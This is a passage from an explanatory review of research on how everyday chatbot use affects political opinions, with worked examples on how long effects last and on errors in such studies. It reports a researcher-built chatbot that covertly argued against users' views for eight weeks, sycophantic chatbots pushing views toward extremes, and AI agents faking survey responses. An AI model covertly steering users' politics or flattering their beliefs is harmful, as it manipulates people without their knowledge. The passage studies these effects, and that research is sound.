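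An ordinary assistant could produce the same passage without anyone intending to help Trump. If the assistant also included how much money the tax would raise and how few people would pay it, the facts would pull the reader in both directions. The invented answers below give a rough illustration of the difference, using the figure of 0.3 points per claim from the British experiments. Each answer contains six facts about a proposal. The calculation assumes that only facts new to the reader count and that facts for opposite sides cancel out.

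| Answer | Facts for and against | New to the reader | Net shift in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 6 for, 0 against | 6 for, 0 against | 1.8 points |
| Leaning | 4 for, 2 against | 4 for, 2 against | 0.6 points |
| Balanced | 3 for, 3 against | 3 for, 3 against | 0 points |
| Balanced, with familiar objections | 3 for, 3 against | 3 for, 1 against | 0.6 points |

The real shifts could be larger or smaller, since the 0.3 comes from chatbots that argued for one side, and some facts matter far more than others. But the pattern explains how an assistant can move opinion without aiming to, and why its effect should usually be smaller than a campaigning chatbot's. In the last row, the balanced answer has the same effect as the leaning one because most of the objections are familiar.

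Most ordinary answers probably contain facts on both sides, at least when they are long enough. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, even answers from the models that favoured Biden included some positive points about Trump. When the Washington Post limited answers to 30 words, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek mostly gave one side, while Gemini and Claude mostly gave both. A voter who wants a one-line answer may therefore get a much more slanted selection of facts than one who reads several paragraphs.

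The wording of the user's question also affects which facts the chatbot gives. Somebody who asks what is wrong with a candidate's tax plan will mostly get criticisms, even from a chatbot that would have given a balanced account if asked to explain the plan.

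## Repeated use over weeks and how fast shifts fade

Most of the experiments described so far measured opinion within minutes of a single conversation. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may be influenced slightly many times in the months before an election. If these small effects last, they could add up even when each is too weak to detect after one conversation. If effects fade within days, even the large ones from campaigning chatbots may be gone by the time people vote.

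### Eight weeks of covert arguing

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla came closest to testing this under everyday conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, whether they supported or opposed it, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

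Eight weeks of covert arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 SD (1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question), compared with 0.36 SD (21 points) for the single open conversation. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not run several analyses and report the most striking one.

The paper's abstract gives no margin of error, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. With three equal groups of about 1,050 people, chance would typically move the difference between two groups by about 0.04 SD. If the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers, and those answers correlated at 0.8 with the later ones, this falls to about 0.026 SD. The 95% interval around the covert effect would then run from about −0.02 to 0.09 SD. The true effect could therefore be zero or more than twice the reported one, but it is very unlikely to be close to the effect of the open conversation.

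### Why the covert effect was so small

The abstract also leaves out how many people dropped out and how often the policy came up. The second number matters a great deal, because someone who never mentioned the policy never got any covert arguments about it. The same average can come from a weak effect on everybody or a strong effect on a few people:

| Share of participants who discussed the policy | Average shift among them needed for 0.034 SD overall |
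|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.068 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

If only a tenth of the participants discussed the policy, the covert arguments would have been nearly as persuasive to those who received them as the open conversation was.

A share of about a tenth is plausible for ordinary use. Suppose a person has 60 conversations with a chatbot in eight weeks. About 3.3% of the WildChat conversations that Zu analysed were political, so about two of the 60 would be political. If one in 20 political conversations touched on this policy, there would be about one conversation about it for every ten people. The 60 and the one in 20 are guesses, and participants may have raised the policy more often than usual because the researchers had asked for their views on it.

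Covert arguments may also be weaker than open ones. A chatbot arguing covertly can perhaps fit only a few slanted sentences into an answer about something else, while an open conversation stays on the policy for several exchanges. Timing could also contribute, because the open conversation came at the end of the eight weeks and its effect had little time to fade if the researchers measured attitudes soon afterwards. The effect of a covert argument from the first week had almost two months to fade.

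If the topic rarely came up, chatbots have little influence on the average person but could have a lot on the few who ask about it. If covert arguments are weak, even the people who ask are fairly safe. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing participants who discussed the policy with those who did not, and that comparison isn't randomized, because people who bring up a policy probably care more about it.

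Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments likely overstate the risk to democracies, since chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that voters contacted by campaigns, unlike participants in an experiment, haven't agreed to pay attention. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted.

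The argument about attention is weaker for everyday use. A campaign's chatbot interrupts people, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about a ballot measure has chosen the topic and wants the answer. Everyday influence is limited instead by how seldom people ask. They rarely ask about an economic policy in an ordinary two months, but they may ask much more often in the last week of a campaign.

### What the unmodified chatbot hides

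The covert chatbot steered people on purpose, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about unintended influence. It tested how much a chatbot with a strong slant on one topic influences people who use it naturally. An accidental slant should usually have less effect than deliberate arguing on the same topic, so a moderate slant probably shifts the average user's view of a single policy very little in two months.

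The experiment cannot measure the effect of ordinary use itself, because every group used a chatbot. Here is an invented example with people who support a tax and start at an average of 70 on a 100-point scale:

| Eight weeks with | Average at the end |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 70 |
| An unmodified chatbot | 67 |
| A covertly arguing chatbot | 66 |

The experiment compares the last two rows, so it finds an effect of 1 point but does not measure the unmodified chatbot's own effect of 3 points. Ordinary use could also move people in the opposite direction. If the unmodified chatbot mostly agreed with people and moved them from 70 to 72, covert arguing might only bring them back to 71.

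The experiment also covered just one policy. A chatbot that leans the same way on taxes, immigration and healthcare would shift a user's views a little on each, and a voter's choice of party depends on all of them together. The combined effect could be larger than the effect on any one policy, although audits suggest that many models lean in different directions on different topics.

### How much remains weeks later

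Researchers measure persistence by surveying both groups again and dividing the later difference between them by the first one. Suppose that after a conversation the treated group is at 60 and the control group is at 50, a difference of 10 points. A month later, the treated group is at 57 and the control group has risen to 53 because of something in the news. The remaining effect is 4 points, so persistence is 40%. Without the control group, 7 of the 10 points would seem to have lasted.

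The best figures come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which followed up with participants in its first experiment after a month. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. More than half of the effect had faded, but chance can't explain what was left, and in that sense the paper is right to call the changes in attitudes durable.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found effects that lasted up to 21 days. Participants had personalised conversations with an AI instructed to strengthen their political views, weaken them, or talk about something else. The issues included housing, immigration and economic policy. People became less confident in their beliefs when the AI argued against them, but not more confident when it argued for them.

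Lower confidence does not necessarily change an answer. Someone who supports a rent cap may become less sure but still support it, so a yes-or-no question would show no effect. The doubt could still matter later, for example by making the person more open to a campaign's arguments.

The failure to strengthen views is some evidence against the fear that sycophantic chatbots make people increasingly certain of what they already believe. But in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people more certain of them. It is not clear why the results differ. People who already feel certain have little room to become more so, which could hide a strengthening effect.

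All of these figures come from chatbots instructed to change or strengthen views. Smaller effects are much harder to track over time. Potter and colleagues, who gave no instruction to persuade, found a shift of about 2 points with a standard error of 0.7. If they had measured again a month later and found a 1-point shift with the same standard error, the best estimate would be that half the effect had lasted, but the data would also be consistent with none or all of it lasting.

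Influence from ordinary answers may fade at a different rate. People might remember an answer better when they asked the question themselves and had a use for it. But the California voters who did better on a quiz while using BallotBot had no advantage a week later without it. Still, a change of opinion can outlast the facts behind it. A voter may forget how much a ballot measure would cost but remember deciding that it was too expensive.

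### Whether weekly pushes add up

A simple model shows what fading does to repeated influence. Suppose each week of chatbot use moves a person's attitude by *d*, and a share *r* of whatever had built up before survives from one week to the next. The total is *d* after one week, *d* + *rd* after two, and *d* + *rd* + *r*²*d* after three. After *n* weeks it is

*d* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

With *d* = 0.01 SD and *r* = 0.8, the total after eight weeks is about 0.042 SD, roughly half of the 0.08 SD that would build up without fading. The total can never pass 0.05 SD, because at that level a fifth of it fades each week, which is 0.01 SD, the same amount that each week adds.

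A value of 0.8 is a reasonable guess for *r*, because 0.8 multiplied by itself four times is 0.41, and the follow-up of GPT-4o's effects found that 36–42% survived for a month. But the long-run total is very sensitive to this number:

| Share surviving each week (*r*) | Total after 8 weeks | Total after a year | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 SD | 0.020 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 0.8 | 0.042 SD | 0.050 SD | 0.05 SD |
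| 0.95 | 0.067 SD | 0.19 SD | 0.20 SD |
| 1 (no fading) | 0.080 SD | 0.52 SD | none |

The same formula gives the weekly effect implied by the 0.034 SD shift that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found after eight weeks. If *r* is 0.8, each week of covert arguing added about 0.008 SD, and even years of it would never produce a shift of more than about 0.04 SD. If nothing faded, each week added about 0.004 SD, and a full year would produce a shift of 0.22 SD. The eight-week result alone is consistent with both cases.

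Measuring attitudes halfway through would not have helped much. After four weeks, the total shift would be 0.024 SD with fading and 0.017 SD without, a difference far smaller than the noise in a sample of this size. Researchers could tell the two cases apart more easily by measuring attitudes again some time after people stop using the chatbot, or by studying a larger effect.

The model also assumes that attitudes fade at a steady rate, and a single follow-up can't test this. Perhaps 60% of each push disappears within a week, and the remaining 40% stays for good. With the same weekly push of 0.01 SD, the two patterns look almost identical for the first two months:

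| | Share of one push left after 4 weeks | After 26 weeks | Total from weekly pushes after 8 weeks | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fading, 20% a week | 41% | less than 1% | 0.042 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 60% fades at once, 40% stays | 40% | 40% | 0.038 SD | 0.21 SD |

After a year, the total under the second pattern is about four times as large. A one-month follow-up is therefore too short to rule out a slow build-up, even though it shows that most of an effect disappears. A six-month follow-up would clearly distinguish the two patterns if the original effect was large enough and enough people came back.

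The weekly shift probably gets smaller if the chatbot keeps giving the same arguments, since people have already heard them. But repetition might also make earlier shifts fade more slowly. Shifts add up only if they go in the same direction. A user who asks about guns one week and healthcare the next may get answers that lean in opposite directions, and a new version of the model can change the lean entirely.

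People also differ in how easily they are persuaded. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 people who had structured conversations with one of four leading LLMs on polarising topics such as climate change. They link persuasion to trust in AI and to emotional appeals. If they are right that only some people are susceptible, an average weekly push of 0.01 SD could be 0.05 SD for a fifth of users and zero for the rest. With *r* = 0.8, the shift among that fifth would approach 0.25 SD, while the average across all users would stay below 0.05 SD.

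The result on emotional appeals is surprising, because facts persuaded people more than emotion did in the experiments with campaigning chatbots. Those experiments are better evidence on what persuades people, since the researchers randomly varied the chatbots' instructions. The role of trust has more support, because Costello and colleagues also found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. But people who trust AI may differ from others in many ways, so trust itself may not make them easier to persuade.

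Because shifts fade, the timing of a conversation also matters. If 80% of a shift survives each week, 80% is left after one week, 41% after four and 17% after eight. Almost none of the shift fades when a voter asks with the ballot in hand, as Mia Taylor did in Los Angeles. How long shifts last therefore matters most for the views on taxes or immigration that people form over months of occasional questions, and least for last-minute help with an obscure race.

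### Taking the chatbot away

Measuring the overall influence of ordinary chatbot use requires a comparison group that does not use chatbots. Since many people already use them, researchers would have to pick some users at random, get them to stop, and compare their political views with those of users who continued.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran an experiment like this between May and July 2026, but measured loneliness and social life rather than politics. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half had to give up AI assistants for 14 days, and the others for one day. Asking both groups to abstain made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected, and was meant to keep dropout similar between them.

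Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites. It also checked the list of recent conversations on their ChatGPT accounts to detect use on a phone or another computer. People in the two-week group received $80 if they complied, and those in the one-day group received $5.71.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.10 SD compared with the one-day group. Participants also reported meeting more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. This later difference may not be a lasting effect of the break, because the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group, although usage records shared by some participants showed no clear difference.

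The experiment shows that researchers can get regular chatbot users to stop. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 81% complied fully. Keeping participants in the study was harder, even with a one-day control group. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, whose bonus was much smaller. Uneven dropout can create a false effect on political views or hide a real one.

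The results also suggest what people might turn to for political questions if they stopped using a chatbot. In the two-week group, 8% of open-ended responses about changes in social life mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who can't ask Claude about a ballot measure might ask a politically active brother or sister, search the web or leave that question blank. A political version of the experiment would compare the chatbot with this mix of alternatives. If friends and family pull people towards their own side more strongly than chatbots do, giving up chatbots could make voters more partisan.

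Search would be a particular problem because blocking the websites of AI assistants does not remove the AI summaries above Google's results, which most American adults already come across. A participant who gave up ChatGPT could still read LLM-written text about the same candidates, so the experiment would measure only the effect of losing the conversations.

Two weeks would also be short. Someone who has 30 conversations a month has about 15 in two weeks, and at WildChat's rate an average of only 0.5 of those would be political. Many participants would therefore miss no political conversations. The last weeks before an election would be a better time, because people ask more about candidates then.

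Other experiments on chatbot use over several weeks have also measured personal well-being. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to type to a chatbot or talk to one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

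Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a plan, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, for an experiment that encourages the treated group to use AI more, the reverse of a deactivation study. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 12,000 French adults that closely matches this plan, and reports that talking to a chatbot may have left people lonelier.

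Each of these designs answers a different question:

| Experiment | What the groups did | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla | Used a covertly arguing or an unmodified chatbot | 8 weeks | Attitude to an economic policy |
| Fang and colleagues | Used a chatbot in different ways | 4 weeks | Loneliness and dependence |
| Fréget and colleagues | Had daily personal conversations with AI or carried on as usual | 28 days | Loneliness and well-being |
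| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI for 14 days or one day | 2 weeks | Loneliness and social life |

Adding a few political questions to the French experiment would have cost little, and its sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. But the experiment would have measured the effect of having more personal conversations with AI, rather than the effect of people's existing use. Few of those conversations would have been about politics.

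A proposal called *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* comes closest to the missing study. It outlines a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 adults that compares using a chatbot freely with using one instructed to give balanced perspectives. It predicts that chatbots might either moderate people's views by getting them to deliberate or reinforce those views by mirroring them. Six months would be long enough to distinguish steady fading from a slow build-up, if the effect is large enough to measure.

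The sample is probably too small to detect an effect of the size that existing evidence suggests. With 300 people per group and a correlation of 0.8 between the first and last answers, an experiment can reliably detect effects of about 0.14 SD or more. The 0.14 SD threshold is four times the effect of eight weeks of covert arguing. The correlation may be lower after six months, which would make small effects even harder to detect. If the study finds no difference, it will therefore rule out only a large effect of the balancing instructions.

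Zhao and colleagues aimed for a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. To detect a political effect of 0.05 SD with the same correlation of 0.8, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to finish. At $40 a week, keeping one group off chatbots for eight weeks would cost more than $700,000 in bonuses alone. People who depend on AI at work, or who use it most, might also refuse to give it up for that long.

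## Sources of error in these studies

Everyday chatbot answers seem to have small effects on political views. Potter and colleagues measured a shift of about 2 points out of 100, and eight weeks of covert arguing moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Errors that would hardly matter when studying a large effect can create or hide effects this small.

### Guessing what the researchers want

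In a typical experiment, a person rates a policy, discusses it with a chatbot and then rates it again. By the second rating, participants can easily guess that the researchers want to know whether the conversation changed their answer. A participant who wants to be helpful may then move the answer a little towards the side the chatbot seemed to favour. This is a demand effect, and it makes chatbots look more influential than they are. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic, such as travel, doesn't remove it, because those conversations give participants no hint about which way to move their rating of the policy.

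Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants help researchers by confirming their expectations. They repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen group what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, where people chose between news stories from different outlets, some were told that the researchers expected them to prefer an outlet friendly to their party, and others were told the opposite. Telling people the purpose made no detectable difference to the results. Offering a 25-cent bonus for confirming the prediction had some effect on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but none on participants from an ordinary survey company.

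This is reassuring for most survey experiments, but less so for chatbot studies. Mummolo and Peterson's participants mostly read a short text and answered questions about it. In older laboratory studies, demand effects came mainly from subtle cues that researchers gave in person, so they are least likely in an automated survey. A chatbot replies and may press a point, which could bring back some of that social pressure. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants also couldn't pick the study's purpose from a list after being told it, and people who don't know the purpose can't act on it. Someone who has just discussed rent control with a chatbot for ten minutes will probably realize that the study is about rent control.

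Mummolo and Peterson separately analyzed people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. The effect of the next experiment was 6 percentage points larger among them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the difference was real, it would have inflated the average effect by 2 to 3 points, from about 18 to 21. An error of that size hardly matters for an effect of 18 points, but it is as large as the whole effect in some chatbot studies. Mummolo and Peterson themselves make an exception for studies of "very small treatment effects".

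Asking the question twice can also hide a real change, because some people want to look consistent. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) gave 13,163 Americans six short political experiments, asking for an opinion once in some and twice in others. Effects were about 20% smaller when people answered twice (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In these experiments, any wish to please the researchers therefore had less influence on people's answers than whatever kept them from changing those answers.

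That loss is usually worth accepting because the extra answer cut the standard error roughly in half. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and the standard error with one question is 1.9 points. With two questions, the estimate shrinks to about 2.4 points and its standard error to 0.95. The estimate is then 2.5 times its standard error instead of 1.6 times, so researchers are more likely to detect the effect even though they underestimate it.

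Experiments by Costello and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr that revealed a chatbot's aim provide more direct evidence. If anything, people shifted less when they knew the aim. However, they learned what the chatbot was trying to do, not what the researchers hoped to find.

Researchers have several ways to reduce demand effects:

- They can put unrelated questions between the two ratings. This may not help much, since Jordan and colleagues found that the distance between the questions made almost no difference.
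- They can ask again later, in what looks like a different study. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, did this at least four weeks after people had talked to a chatbot posing as a Democrat or a Republican. Nearly all the effects had gone. A demand effect would disappear in this way, but so would a real effect that fades, so a disguised survey after a day or two would be more informative.
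- They can measure behaviour, such as signing a real petition. People are less likely to do something with consequences just to please a researcher.

When researchers can't rule out a demand effect, they can create one on purpose to see how large it could be. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) tested this method on eleven standard laboratory games. In an invented example, people discuss a tax with a chatbot and then rate the tax. Half are told that the researchers expect high ratings, and their average rating is 56. The other half are told that the researchers expect low ratings, and their average is 52. A control group that discussed travel instead averages 51 and 49 after the same two hints. If these hints are stronger than any that people pick up by themselves, the true effect of discussing the tax is between 1 point (52 minus 51) and 7 points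 (56 minus 49).

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that these effects are probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. That probably holds for the large shifts that campaigning chatbots produce, but it is less certain for a shift of 1 or 2 points. However, four out of five of Potter and colleagues' participants gave exactly the same answer before and after, which doesn't suggest that they were generally eager to please.

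### People who drop out

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but they stay alike only if the same kinds of people finish the study in both. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on support for a carbon tax, and two groups of 1,000 people both average 50 on a 100-point scale of support. In the treated group, 100 people who dislike the tax, and who average 20, quit because the chatbot irritates them. The remaining 900 average 53.3, since (1,000 × 50 − 100 × 20) / 900 = 53.3, while the control group still averages 50. The 3.3-point difference comes entirely from who quit, but it looks as if the chatbot raised support.

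Equal dropout rates don't rule this out. If 100 keen supporters, averaging 80, quit the control group because they find a chat about travel boring, the control group's average falls to 46.7. Both groups have now lost 10% of their members, and the false effect has doubled to 6.7 points.

Asking for participants' opinions before the conversation lets researchers see what those who quit believed at the start and whether those who stayed changed their views. It doesn't correct the bias that arises when people leave because of how the conversation affects them. If people who find the chatbot convincing stay and people who find it annoying leave, the average change among those who stay will overstate the chatbot's influence, whatever their starting opinions.

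Researchers can still calculate how large the error might be. A common method, called Lee bounds after the economist David Lee, assumes that the treatment can make people quit but never makes them stay. In the first example, everyone in the control group finished and 90% of the treated group did, so about 100 people in the control group would have quit if they had been treated. Nobody knows who they are, so the researchers remove the 100 lowest answers from the control group, then restore them and remove the 100 highest.

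If the control group's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, its average becomes 55 the first time and 45 the second. Subtracting these from the treated group's average of 53.3 puts the effect between −1.7 and 8.3 points. That range includes the true effect, zero, but is so wide that the experiment provides almost no information about a small effect.

*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of participant losses in an election study. The study tested whether chatbots and AI-written articles could make American voters more resistant to false rumours about fraud in the 2024 election. The chatbots followed a script, so the results don't measure unintended influence, but any two-wave study could lose participants in similar ways.

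| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Randomly assigned to a group | 8,093 |
| Analysed in the first survey, before the election | 5,432 |
| Answered again in the week after the election | 4,385 |

Only 54% of the people originally assigned took both surveys, and this is the figure that matters for random assignment. Among people who took the first survey, about 81% returned for the second.

In the first survey, 66% of the treated group and 68% of the control group finished, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The treated group's trust in the national election was 0.26 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. The Lee bounds, which account for the gap in completion, run from 0.09 to 0.34. Even with a gap of only 2 percentage points, the true effect could be about a third as large as the measured one, though it would still be positive.

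Those bounds cover only the first survey. For the second, Linegar and colleagues used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values predicted from the person's earlier answers. In a simple version of the analysis, the effect on belief in the rumours barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.22 points. The method assumes that people who dropped out would have answered like similar people who came back. That assumption may be wrong if the treatment drove some of them away.

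Many researchers only test whether dropout differs between groups. Kim and colleagues kept 82% of their 1,983 participants for the disguised follow-up and found no significant difference in dropout between groups. But Linegar and colleagues also found no significant difference in first-survey completion, and their bounds were still wide. In the published peer reviews of Lin and colleagues' election experiments, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one reviewer asked for a diagram of exclusions, dropouts and returning participants, even though the team had reported that dropout did not differ between groups.

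People can also stay in a study without taking part. In Linegar and colleagues' study, 31% of those assigned to a chatbot sent fewer than three messages. Leaving out people who had hardly engaged with the chatbot or article increased the estimated fall in belief in the rumours from 0.32 to 0.46 points. But the treated group was less likely than the control group to engage with its chatbot (67% against 71%), so leaving these people out may bring back the bias that random assignment had removed. Linegar and colleagues sensibly use 0.32 as their main result.

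### Samples too small for the effect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is about

15.7 × (1 − *R*²) / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect in SDs and *R*² is the share of the variation that people's earlier answers explain. Because *d* is squared, an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

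| True effect | People per group, no earlier answers | People per group, earlier answers explain 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD (one openly persuasive conversation) | 120 | 44 |
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 | 570 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 2,300 |
| 0.034 SD (eight weeks of covert arguing) | 13,600 | 4,900 |

The last figure may be too low. If asking twice shrinks an effect by a fifth, as Jordan and colleagues found, a true effect of 0.034 SD would be measured as about 0.027 SD, and detecting it would take about 7,600 people per group, still far fewer than 13,600. The eight-week experiment had about 1,050 per group, so even with good earlier answers it had about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it reported.

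A small study that finds "no effect" is weak evidence that there is none. With 100 people per group and no measure of their views beforehand, the 95% interval around an estimate of exactly zero extends about 0.28 standard deviations in either direction. An effect more than five times as large as the one Potter and colleagues measured in their experiment on Biden and Trump would fit within that interval. The interval is the useful result because it shows how large an effect the data can rule out.

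Small studies that do find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. Suppose the true effect is 0.05 SD and a study has 250 people per group. An estimate has to reach about 0.175 SD to count as significant, so any significant result in the right direction will be at least 3.5 times the true effect. About one significant result in 15 would point in the wrong direction. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published effects of ordinary chatbot use will be too large on average, even if every team does its work properly.

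### Professional survey takers and AI-written answers

Many of these experiments recruited people from paid online panels such as Prolific, whose members take an unusually large number of surveys. In samples studied by Jordan and colleagues, the typical Prolific participant had completed at least 30 other surveys in the past month, and the typical participant from Lucid, another commercial source, had completed at least 15. The typical member of AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits randomly selected Americans, had completed two.

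Panels also differ in how carefully people answer. Jordan and colleagues included six quality checks in their Prolific and Lucid surveys and excluded anyone who failed at least two. This removed 38 people (1%) from Prolific and 681 (12%) from Lucid. Careless answers usually make an effect look smaller. If a tenth of each group clicks at random, a true effect of 3 points becomes 2.7, and the extra noise makes it harder to detect.

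Survey panels might also exaggerate the effect. A reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper pointed out that someone willing to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot for a survey may be more open to its arguments than a distracted voter. This criticism applies more to campaign chatbots than to everyday use, where people start the conversation themselves. Whether everyday users resemble Prolific members in other ways is unknown.

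A newer worry is that some participants don't write their own answers. Jordan and colleagues note that people who want to earn money quickly can use generative AI to complete surveys. In a chatbot experiment, a participant could paste the chatbot's messages into another chatbot and copy back the replies, or have an AI agent complete the whole survey. The conversation would look thoughtful even though no person had considered the arguments.

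Random assignment spreads AI-written answers across both groups, but those answers can still bias the results. An LLM that keeps giving the same invented opinion makes the effect look smaller. One that has just processed a conversation full of arguments might instead report a clear change of opinion. LLMs may also be especially likely to guess what researchers want, as Törnberg and Schimmel's audit suggested.

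Even a small share of answers written by LLMs can distort a study's result. If 5% of a treated group are LLMs that each report a 20-point change, they add 1 point to the average, about half of the effect that Potter and colleagues found. Their experiment took place in mid-2024, when agents that could fill in a survey were much less capable, so the problem is probably more serious for recent studies. Attention checks that catch a careless person are unlikely to catch a capable LLM. Blocking copy and paste, recording how people type, or having them speak their answers would make cheating harder, and a panel that people can't join just by signing up should attract fewer cheats.

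### Compared with what

The choice of control group can change a result as much as any mistake. In this invented example, people who discuss a tax with a chatbot end up at 54 on a 100-point scale:

| What the control group did | Its average | Measured effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 4 points |
| Chatted about travel | 50 | 4 points |
| Wrote down their own thoughts about the tax | 51 | 3 points |
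| Searched the web | 53 | 1 point |

All four effects are correct, but each compares the chatbot with a different alternative. Web search, for example, is the right comparison for a voter who would otherwise have used Google. To estimate the influence on an election, the best control is what voters would have done without the chatbot. If half of them would have searched and half would have done nothing, the effect is 2.5 points.

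If Luettgau and colleagues had compared the chatbot in their trial only with doing nothing, they would have credited it with a shift in policy views that web search also produced.

Leaving out a control group is a more serious error. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, opinions were clearly more spread out afterward than before (p < 0.01). Without the travel control group, they could have reported that ordinary chatbots polarize people.

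A control conversation can also have effects of its own. Linegar and colleagues gave their control group AI-written material about voting plans and the voting rights of people convicted of felonies, which might affect trust in elections. They varied the order of the two subjects and found no sign of a problem, but this check can't detect an effect that both subjects share.

Kim and colleagues used as their baseline a chatbot that posed as a member of the participant's own party and agreed with them. Relative to this baseline, a chatbot that posed as a member of the opposing party but agreed with the participant narrowed the gap between their feelings towards the two parties by 5.3 points. If the baseline chatbot widened the gap by 2 points, the improvement over no conversation would be only 3.3 points.

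### Topics chosen for people

Effects are easier to detect on topics where people are easily persuaded, so researchers have good reason to choose them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for instance, tested a warning label on issues where earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. That choice makes sense for testing a label, but it overstates how much chatbots change people's views on an average issue.

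Letting participants choose the topic has the opposite drawback. In the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, people discussed the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. A reviewer noted that people with clear priorities may also have the firmest opinions about them. Kim and colleagues let people pick an issue from a list and write down their position. They found no sign that up to four exchanges with a disagreeing chatbot made people's positions more moderate or more extreme than exchanges with an agreeing one did.

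Neither method matches everyday use. People ask chatbots about things that matter to them, often because they haven't made up their minds. An experiment could come closer by asking people which parts of their ballot they are unsure about and then letting them write their own questions.

### The largest of many results

A study with several topics, models and groups of voters produces dozens of estimates, and some will look impressive by luck. If a study runs 20 independent tests and none of the effects exist, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The largest estimate also tends to be too large. If those 20 estimates each have a standard error of 2 points, the highest will typically be almost 4 points by chance alone.

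Hewitt and colleagues tested whether their six models had different effects on each of 12 topics and found a significant difference on one, American emissions targets (p = 0.01). With 12 tests, there is about an 11% chance of getting at least one such result by luck. They rightly adjusted for the number of tests and concluded that the result was not good evidence of a difference.

A reviewer of the study by Lin and colleagues counted more than 40 statistical models in its supplement with no adjustment for multiple comparisons. The reviewer thought some results would not survive adjustment, including the difference between conversations about policy and about personality in the American experiment (p = 0.038). The team had argued that adjustment is unnecessary when a study tests one main hypothesis. That is reasonable for the main finding, that the chatbots moved people towards a candidate,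 but it doesn't justify leaving the comparisons between smaller groups unadjusted. The reviewer was satisfied with a later version.

The gap of almost 23 points over psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts is also more likely to be too high than too low, because it comes from a subgroup of an experiment with only about 500 participants. A study's main result is a better starting point for estimating the effect of a typical conversation, ideally one that the researchers specified before collecting the data.

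### Stated votes and actual votes

Most of these experiments measure only what people say. One reviewer of Lin and colleagues' paper criticised it for not measuring any real behaviour, and another asked for a separate analysis of people who crossed the midpoint of the scale.

Asking people afterwards how they voted is better, but some who stayed at home say they voted. This usually makes an effect on turnout look smaller. Suppose a chatbot raises real turnout from 60% to 62%, and half of the people who didn't vote claim that they did. Reported turnout is then 80% in the control group and 81% in the treated group, so the measured effect is half the real one. If talking to a voting-guide chatbot makes people more embarrassed to admit that they stayed at home, more of them will claim to have voted, which can make the effect look larger.

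American researchers can check turnout against public records, which list who voted but not for whom. An experiment could still measure effects on vote choice by introducing a chatbot in some randomly chosen precincts and comparing their official results with those of other precincts, but it would need a great many precincts to detect a small effect.

### Models replaced before publication

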